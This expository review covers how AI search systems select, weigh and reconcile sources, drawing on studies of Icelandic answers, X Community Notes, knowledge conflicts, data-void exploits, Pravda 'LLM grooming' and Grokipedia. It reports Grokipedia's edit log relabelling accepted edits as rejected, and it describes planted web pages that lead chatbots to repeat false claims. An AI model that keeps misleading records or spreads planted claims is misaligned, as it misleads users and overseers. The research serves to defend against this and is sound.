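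The reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187). Of their 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In the comments, they complained most often about partisan outlets (17 comments), opinion pieces (16) and second-hand reports where the original was available (15). They flagged a source in only 6% of the answers from the curated collection, but the only reason they could choose for those articles was "outdated", so the two rates aren't fairly comparable.

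The collection's weakness was coverage. The table shows the percentage of evaluations in which an answer met each criterion, first for all answers and then only for those that addressed the question.

| Criterion | Curated, all | Web, all | Curated, if it answered | Web, if it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5 | 91.5 | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0 | 80.7 | 89 | 85 |
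| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4 | 78.9 | 92 | 81 |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4 | 67.3 | 87 | 72 |

Of the curated answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the material was insufficient. For a public service, this is much better than a confident guess. When the collection covered a question, reviewers were more willing to publish the curated answer than a web answer. However, the last two columns compare different sets of questions, and the collection may have covered the easier ones.

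Readers would have had trouble spotting the web answers with poor sources. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), and the differences in language, scope and invented content were not statistically significant. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency and relevance to the question do not indicate whether the sources are sound. That is slightly too strong, since answers with flagged sources did a little worse on all of these criteria, and a larger sample might show a weak connection.

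The flags are individual opinions. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, too few to measure how well reviewers agreed. One reviewer judged a page unreliable because it was oddly formatted, and another used a comment to argue about what the referendum really meant. A third distinguished more carefully between uses of a page. This reviewer had flagged it when an answer used it for facts, but found it very suitable in an answer about what people were saying in the debate.

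### Whose news did the system cite?

Einarsson and colleagues also used a 2024 national survey to examine the politics of the Icelandic news outlets cited in the web answers. For each outlet, they subtracted the share of its audience on the left from the share on the right. They then averaged the results over 153 citations, so outlets the system cited more often counted more. The average was +0.17, compared with about zero for the whole population. On a second scale, from nationalist to internationalist, the average matched the population. But the only two cited outlets with nationalist-leaning audiences, Útvarp Saga and Fréttin.is, were both flagged, and Útvarp Saga was flagged more than any other outlet.

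An audience's politics are only a rough guide to an article's content. The news site Vísir was flagged eight times, and every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. Vísir publishes these pieces separately from its news, but a rating for the whole site would not have distinguished between the two.

The most striking gap was the public broadcaster, RÚV, which the system never cited in 287 web answers. RÚV is Iceland's most widely used news source, and the survey's respondents rated it the most politically independent. The prompt's list of trusted sites may seem to explain this, because its "reputable news outlets" included an Irish fishing magazine and the Irish branch of the European Movement, a pro-EU organisation, but not RÚV.

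A second experiment makes that explanation unlikely. The researchers ran the questions again, once with the list and once without. The list raised the share of citations to listed sites only from 12% to 21%, and RÚV received 50 citations in both runs. The tilt to the right also disappeared in both. The model, questions and search tool were the same as in the main study, and the prompt was nearly the same, but the model now returned its citations in a fixed format, and the runs took place a few days apart. RÚV's absence from the main study therefore reflects one configuration of the system and does not show that Gemini avoids public broadcasters. (The next section covers whether models prefer some sources to others when both are in front of them.) Zhen and colleagues found similar instability in China, where the app and the website of the same platform shared only about half of their cited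 domains.

### AI and human fact-checkers on X

In Iceland, the web search often led to opinion pieces, but a different system working on different questions cited stronger sources than people did. On the social network X, users can write Community Notes for misleading posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X now also accepts notes from AI systems.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such system from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. The researchers compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts. The table shows what share of the notes cited each site.

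| Site | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Instagram | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| YouTube | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Snopes (a fact-checking site) | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Li and Bakker also looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' sources 3.21. The difference is small, and the ratings covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. The AI's sources also scored higher in a second set of ratings, 0.79 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that set combines six others, including Media Bias/Fact Check, so it isn't a fully independent check.

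Many of the unrated links led to social media, for which these ratings aren't a fair measure. If a note corrects a claim about what a politician posted, the post itself is the best source. But 2.6% of the human notes cited posts by Grok, X's own chatbot, compared with 0.4% of the AI notes. People who rated the notes also thought the AI's sources were better. On posts with both kinds of note, raters praised the sources in an average of 58% of favourable ratings for AI notes, against 51% for human notes. These results describe a single system, which was instructed to use sources from across the political spectrum. Other AI writers on X may choose sources differently.

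### Who gets left off the list?

The main objection to lists of trusted sources is that they favour established institutions and well-documented languages. A large newspaper has a rating, while a village archive or a new research group usually has none, however careful its work. Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers, and few organisations rate what those speakers publish. AI search may add to the imbalance. A 2026 study by Alipour and colleagues, quoted by Zhen and colleagues, found that AI search engines tend to cite voices that are already prominent.

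A whole field can share a blind spot. Goldman describes how a profession that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to collect some kinds of evidence, or to see their importance. Outsiders find this hard to distinguish from good quality control. Levy points out that dissenting researchers get few citations and rarely appear in leading journals. Their opponents attribute this to the quality of the work, while the dissenters blame gatekeeping. Einarsson and colleagues add that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is an uncomfortable position for a public body.

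Defenders of lists can reply that a system without one still selects sources, only with less scrutiny. Nobody at Evrópuvefur decided to leave out RÚV, for example. Open search may also be riskiest for small languages, which have few good pages on many questions to compete with planted ones. And established sources often deserve their standing, since they tend to name their editors, publish corrections and have a record that others can examine. This last reply is only partly convincing, because if those practices are what matter, a list should use them as its criteria, so that a small archive with good methods can qualify too.

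Some of the harm comes from treating unrated sources as unreliable. A separate grade for "unknown", like the F in the intelligence system, would avoid this. Einarsson and colleagues suggest showing readers where each claim comes from, having an independent body label the sources, or letting users choose which sites a search may use. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how these measures would affect readers. They also warn that an answer can be one-sided even if each of its sources is judged reliable, which is a question of due weight rather than authority.

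Speakers of a small language may be best served by a good collection of their own. Evrópuvefur's archive, the work of 87 contributors, gave Icelanders vetted answers in their own language that no international list could have supplied. But its main public funding lasted only from 2011 to 2013, and by 2026 nobody had updated the articles for 13 years.

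## What do models do when their sources disagree?

A 2012 article and a 2026 news report may give different answers to the same question about the European Union, and a system that retrieves both has to handle the disagreement. Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a quarter of unambiguous questions brought up contradictory web pages.

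Knowledge conflicts can occur between retrieved documents, between a document and the model's parametric memory, or within that memory if the training text contained contradictory versions of a fact. Readers can discover that two documents disagree by opening them, but they can't see a conflict between a document and memory, because the answer gives only one of the two versions.

### A document against memory

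Studies long seemed to disagree about whether models follow a passage that contradicts their memory. In one study, models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the passage about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to how the researchers made the passages. If they swap one name in a genuine passage, other details still point to the original answer, but a passage written to fit the false answer has no such clues.

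Jeripity Venkata then asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other works, and accompanied each question with a single sentence that gave a wrong answer. One of the less plausible sentences named John Farrow, who died in 1954, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the wrong answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions, asked with a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge.

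| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had answered, obscure subjects | Shown after the model had answered, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

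The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong answer or a guess. But when the false sentence came with the question, four of the five models also followed it at least 94% of the time on well-known subjects. Accurate documents can easily correct a model that defers this much, but false ones can mislead it just as easily. Instructions had the largest effect of anything in the study, but to use them, a developer has to decide in advance whether the documents or the model's memory should take priority.

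*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are disputed. Yet those are the facts for which a model most needs documents. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but nearly all the questions in that study were about stable facts.

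### Five kinds of disagreement

When documents disagree with each other, the right response depends on why. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, distinguish five situations and propose a response for each:

| Situation | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Pages say the *Titanic* sailed on "10 April 1912" and in "April 1912" | One direct answer, without hedging |
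| Complementary information | Buses beat cars on some routes, and cars beat buses on others | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Pages disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarise the positions neutrally |
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, and perhaps mention the older ones |
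| Misinformation | A page gives the last day of a television season as its first | Ignore the page that is wrong |

Annotators classified 458 questions, each with about nine Google results. To tell complementary information from conflicting opinions, they asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the pages. Only five questions involved misinformation, so the dataset is of little use for studying how models handle it.

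Cattan and colleagues then gave the questions and search results to several models from 2024 and 2025, and had a language model judge whether each answer followed the expected response. With an ordinary prompt, scores ranged from 59% for Gemma 3 27B to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. The table breaks down the Gemini result, in per cent.

| Situation | Ordinary prompt | Model names the situation first | Prompt gives the correct situation |
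|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78 | 75 | 90 |
| Complementary information | 83 | 83 | 95 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36 | 73 | 88 |

When the pages held conflicting opinions, Gemini's faulty answers gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. When the pages agreed or some were merely out of date, its faulty answers often hedged where a plain answer was possible. Ordinary measures would have missed both problems. With the same prompt, at least 87% of each model's answers included the correct fact where there was one, and each model's sources supported at least 90% of its factual sentences.

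The category of conflicting opinions is too broad. It includes both whether humans are fundamentally good and whether paracetamol works better than a placebo. A neutral summary suits the first question, but drug trials can differ greatly in quality, and a summary that treats them alike may mislead.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to follow similar steps. The model judges each document, names the kind of conflict, and then answers or refuses. The documents didn't contain enough information to answer 128 of the 736 test questions. Training raised the models' F1 scores for refusing when necessary from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83, but it did not consistently help them adopt the right answer when there was only one.

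### When only the source differs

Web pages differ in style, date and detail as well as in who published them, so these tests can't isolate the effect of the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed the other differences. They invented 373 people, organisations, buildings and the like, so the models could not know the answers from memory. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. They presented both records as plain tables and attributed them to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

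Each model had to choose between answer A and answer B. Its source preference is the change in the probability of A when the sources are named:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose two tables give conflicting answers, A and B, and a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias toward answer A itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Gemma-3-4B preferred a government agency over a table marked "No source available" by 29.6 points, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 80%, but it preferred a government agency over a social media user by only 3.4 points.

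All 13 models favoured records with a source over records without one. In their combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Asking a model directly which source is more credible did not reliably predict its choices. The stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices but significantly stronger in 139 of 195 comparisons, and it was reversed in 38.

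When two records are equally plausible and neither has a source, a model can't tell from them which is right, so it should abstain. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it the most, at 59%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

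Schuster and colleagues next tested a government record against a conflicting record from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table shows how much the average preference changed compared with having no extra table or user.

| Social media version | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
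| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to its version, even when both copies came from the same user. When it appeared once but named two users, they kept to the government version. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. They should give more weight to a second user, who may have independent evidence (though a copied report adds little), than to a second copy of one user's table, which adds no information.

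Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original order. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B on records with a repeated table to match the answer probabilities the original model gave without the repetition. They trained it on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, using a prompt that asked it to consider credibility. In comparisons between government and no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The preference for government also weakened, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

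The result covers one small model and simple tables. A developer could also delete exact copies before the model reads them, although rewritten copies are harder to find. The training also preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, whether or not it is sensible.

### Do newer models weigh sources better?

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including several much stronger ones. In their scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact, such as where an item was. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two sources' track records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

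| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat any of these choices as correct, but a simple calculation suggests a standard. If A and B are the only possibilities and equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the better source's answer are

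(7/8 · 1/2) / (1/8 · 1/2) = 7 to 1

A model that has to choose between conflicting sources should always take the answer from the source with the better record, and swapping the records should reverse every choice. GPT-6 Sol did this. Qwen3.8-27B could say which source had the better record, but its choices didn't depend on the records. Adding a written rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of the records by 39 and 47 points in two related Qwen models, so a weak response to the records can be at least partly corrected.

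At least one newer model also distinguished repetition from independent evidence. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and adding another speaker who passed on the same observation changed them by 6. Adding a speaker with a separate observation changed them by 59 points. But these scenarios stated where each report came from, which web pages seldom do.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed more recent evidence more consistently than evidence labelled as more reliable. This helps when a figure keeps rising, such as a count of countries, but not when the newest page is a careless rewrite of an older one.

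### Real outlets, identical articles

Unlike invented sources, the BBC and Fox News have reputations that a model has read a great deal about. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which article had the higher journalistic standards. It also ran similar tests with scientific venues and online shops. The models were mostly small and included GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The larger ones had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

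Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They used credentials less consistently. They reliably favoured venues with a higher h5-index, a measure of recent citations, but some models preferred outlets with more followers and others those with fewer. The effect of an outlet's age could depend on whether the prompt gave its founding year or its age in years. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. A model can thus rate a source lower because it doesn't recognise it, and might rate an impostor higher because its name looks familiar.

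Khan and colleagues also had models pick one of three real articles on each of 3,855 news events. The articles came from AllSides, which presents coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names without changing the articles noticeably shifted the choices. Models picked an article from a right-leaning outlet more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. An apparent preference for a political viewpoint can therefore be partly a preference for certain publishers.

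Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference. They could follow more specific instructions. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to choose an Amazon seller by price, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. The model can compare prices, but "don't be biased" doesn't define an unbiased choice. Hiding the outlets' names removes their influence more reliably, but also removes useful information about the sources.

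### Which papers do models cite?

Models still favor some sources over others when names are hidden. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. They kept the titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote short reviews and position papers. For each piece, a model saw 30 randomly selected papers and could cite at most ten.

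The 12 most-cited papers received 23% to 30% of a model's citations, compared with 16% if it had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured many of the same papers, usually those about core methods rather than applications. Even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration, so consulting several models would reduce the concentration but not eliminate it.

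Eight experts chose from the same lists for 53 of the writing tasks. Their 12 most-cited papers received 18.9% of the citations, close to the 18.7% expected by chance. On the same tasks, the models' figures ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. This comparison is limited because one expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, and because choices pooled from several people will be more varied than those of one model. The experts' choices showed no measurable consistency, so they don't establish which papers deserved a citation. The study does show that the models tend to choose the same papers, and if many researchers use them to draft reviews, the same papers could be overlooked each time.

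### Measuring whether an answer admits the conflict

Most tests of grounding count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it. ConflictScore, the measure that Liu and colleagues developed, splits an answer into single claims and compares each with every document. It then reports the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents (CS-C). A second figure (CS-R) gives the share of contradicting documents among those that take a position, averaged over the claims. Lower is better for both. Suppose an answer makes three claims about Mill Bridge:

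| Claim | Documents that support it | Documents that contradict it | Contradicting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1904 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ada Cole designed it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| It cost £12,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Two of the three claims have evidence on both sides, so CS-C is 0.67. CS-R is the average of the last column, 0.25. If the answer had instead included "most sources give 1904, but one gives 1905", all four documents would count as support and that claim would score zero, because a document needs to support only part of a claim.

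Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write reports from contradictory pages on 100 controversial subjects. With a basic prompt, between 51% and 54% of the claims had evidence both for and against them. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts lowered that share by one or two percentage points for the two GPT models and raised it by two for Qwen. The small changes may partly reflect how the measure counts conflicts. If a report says that one source gives 1904 and another gives 1905, the scoring program may split this into two claims and count both as conflicts, even though the report acknowledges the disagreement. A model can also improve its score by leaving out disputed matters.

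The scores can still help a model revise its answers. On TruthfulQA, telling Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about conflicts in its evidence and letting it answer again raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%. A prompt that only encouraged careful use of evidence raised it to 86.8%. But revision can also make a correct answer wrong. One model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, where only import and sale are banned, then changed its answer because more of the pages contradicted it than supported it. ConflictScore counts every document equally, so it doesn't distinguish a dispute between good sources from a good source contradicted by a bad one.

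### Giving reliable documents more weight

A simple remedy is to multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its source type. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes this for health questions, with weights of 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.9 and a government page has 0.6. The blog post scores 0.9 · 0.50 = 0.45 and the government page scores 0.6 · 0.90 = 0.54, so the government page ranks higher.

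The weights are assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, and a fixed weight per type cannot distinguish a reliable blog from an unreliable one. The method also doesn't help when two peer-reviewed papers disagree. Unknown sources get a weight of 0.40, lower than even user-generated content. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) instead adjusts each source's score according to whether it contributed to correct answers, based on user feedback. This lets a new source build a reputation, but it depends on users knowing when an answer is wrong.

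Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, weigh the evidence in each passage rather than the reputation of its publisher. A small model estimates how strongly the passage supports each possible answer and how much it leaves open. Suppose one passage gives 0.8 to 1904 and leaves 0.2 open, while another gives 0.6 to 1905 and leaves 0.4 open. Multiplying these gives four parts:

- 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32 for 1904
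- 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 for 1905
- 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08 open
- 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 in conflict

The standard rule for combining such evidence discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 1904 a share of 62% and leaves only 15% uncertain. EvidentialRAG can instead count the conflict as uncertainty, which raises the uncertain share to 56%. Depending on its thresholds, the system then explains the disagreement or declines to answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, using Llama 3 models from 2024, its estimated hallucination rate was 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method. But a well-written false passage can still look like strong evidence, since the method doesn't consider who published it.

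### Evidence or bias?

It can be reasonable for a model to favour some sources over others. If a civil registry and an anonymous user give different birth dates for the same person, the registry is more likely to be right. But Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but add that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account.

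A model's preference for one source is harder to judge when the source's label is the only evidence. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models changed their answers much more when a claim came from "human experts" than when the same claim came from friends or other language models. The study calls this a bias because the claims were uninformative on average and the expert label led models towards wrong answers as well as right ones. But the prompt didn't indicate that the claims were uninformative, and experts usually are better informed, so deferring to them was reasonable. The same reasoning applies to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), in which a wrong answer from an apparently credible outside source swayed models far more often than one the user believed.

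There is more reason to call a model's preference for a source biased when the preference changes with things that have no bearing on reliability, such as a second copy of a table or the way a prompt states an outlet's age. The same is true when the preference persists despite good evidence against the source, as it did with the always-wrong source in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* suggests varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively it is written, while keeping the possible answers the same. A model that weighs evidence well should change its answer when the better source supports a different one, but not when the weaker source is just written more convincingly. To score such a test, someone has to decide which source should prevail on each question. That is feasible for a birth date in a register,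 but much harder when good sources disagree.

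## What happens when false or machine-written material enters the sources?

A grounded answer inherits the mistakes of its sources. When a question came with a false sentence, the models Jeripity Venkata tested nearly always adopted it. A web search can just as easily supply such a sentence.

The risk is greatest where few good pages exist. A false page on a well-covered subject competes with many accurate ones, but on an obscure subject, or in the first hours after an event, it may be the only match. Researchers call this a data void. With a list of search results, the reader could at least see that the sources were an odd mix of blogs and forums, but a chatbot turns the same pages into one fluent paragraph.

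In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red. They published one web page for each claim, then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited it included a warning. Questions about breaking news were the most exposed, and questions built on conspiracy theories were the least.

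Asking in a sceptical tone helped a little. The page still appeared in 28% of answers, compared with 31% for neutral questions, but the share of those answers with a warning rose from 16% to 41%. The researchers planted no pages on well-covered subjects, so the study can't show how much safer those subjects are.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of at least 150 pro-Russian websites run from Moscow. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model. Few people read the sites. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers think the network mainly aims to reach search engines and language models, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

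In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, as Sadeghi recounts in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (2026).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a re-test that April and got a very different result. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly while casting doubt on the claim. All 34 references to Pravda came in reply to narrow prompts, 14 to prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 to prompts about details found only in Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the references better than grooming does.

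The two explanations are easier to combine than this suggests, because a propagandist can create a void and fill it. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, whom Russian state media described as a Danish fighter pilot killed in a Russian strike on a Ukrainian city. Hansen did not exist, so a search for his name could find only false pages until somebody debunked the story.

Newer tests cover other state-backed falsehoods. The UK think tank Demos asked five models about claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by the late leader of Russia's Wagner Group (reported in Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on pro-China claims (Lin and Blachez, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, 2026). NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested the six most used chatbots in the US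 (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

| Test | False claims | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Pravda claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Demos, published July 2026 | 50 from the fake organisation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 17% |
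| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 10 favourable to China | Repeating the claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 from Russia, China and Iran | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |

The wording of the prompts explains part of the spread. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard's first audit for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing all of them. Lin and Blachez wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. Their main figures leave out the third kind.

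A shortage of other coverage also matters. In the same test, chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan but only 20% of those about the West. The rate ranged from 15% for English questions about the West to 38% for Mandarin questions about Taiwan. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media provide little coverage of Taiwan's local news, which lets Chinese state media dominate the results.

The choice of models also affects the averages. Across both languages, ChatGPT repeated false claims 13% of the time and DeepSeek 40%. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini accounted for two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim. Some of the models were already old when tested. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a model the company has since retired, and Lin and Blachez list Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among the models they tested.

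Finally, the tests treat refusals differently. In August 2024, chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions about the news and repeated false claims in 18% of cases. A year later they declined none and repeated false claims in 35% of cases, according to the NewsGuard report quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Refusals counted in a chatbot's favour in that test, but *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) counted them as failures. It found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China claims, mainly because they often refused to answer.

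These rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because every question was about a known falsehood. NPR's more informative comparison with search engines found that the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results did worse than both. Ordinary search results counted as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically.

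### From the web into the weights

A developer can block a website from search results, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains about 2 billion pages.

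It is still unclear whether these pages have changed any model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the model couldn't reproduce text from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, and its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore stronger than its evidence. The evidence about Chinese state media is more direct. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* that examined a widely used training dataset. Almost a quarter of the dataset's text about China's political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with phrasing the state had coordinated across its media.

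### Grokipedia

Machine-written material can also cause trouble when nobody sets out to deceive. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, in October 2025. It began with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. xAI hasn't published its method, but Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said programmers told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

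Readers can suggest corrections to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026), DiResta and Robertson report that these decisions, which had typically taken about three minutes, stopped in late April. They checked 34,519 pages and found no decisions from the following three months. They also found that some accepted edits had been relabelled as rejected in the log, although the changes were still in the articles. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

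The most complete study of the articles, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), dates from the launch. It collected 99.8% of them and found that 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copies. One, about an Indian power station, shared Wikipedia's wording, including the slip "Commissioned on 1996".

Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia more in its citations than in its text. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. At least one "blacklisted" source appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia has an advantage when its own editors set the standard, but Grokipedia's sources were also less reliable by independent ratings of websites.

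Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia cites academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in matching articles and found that the academic share was usually lower in Grokipedia. That result held for 200 articles on core topics collected in September 2026, so it is the better guide to how Grokipedia treats major subjects.

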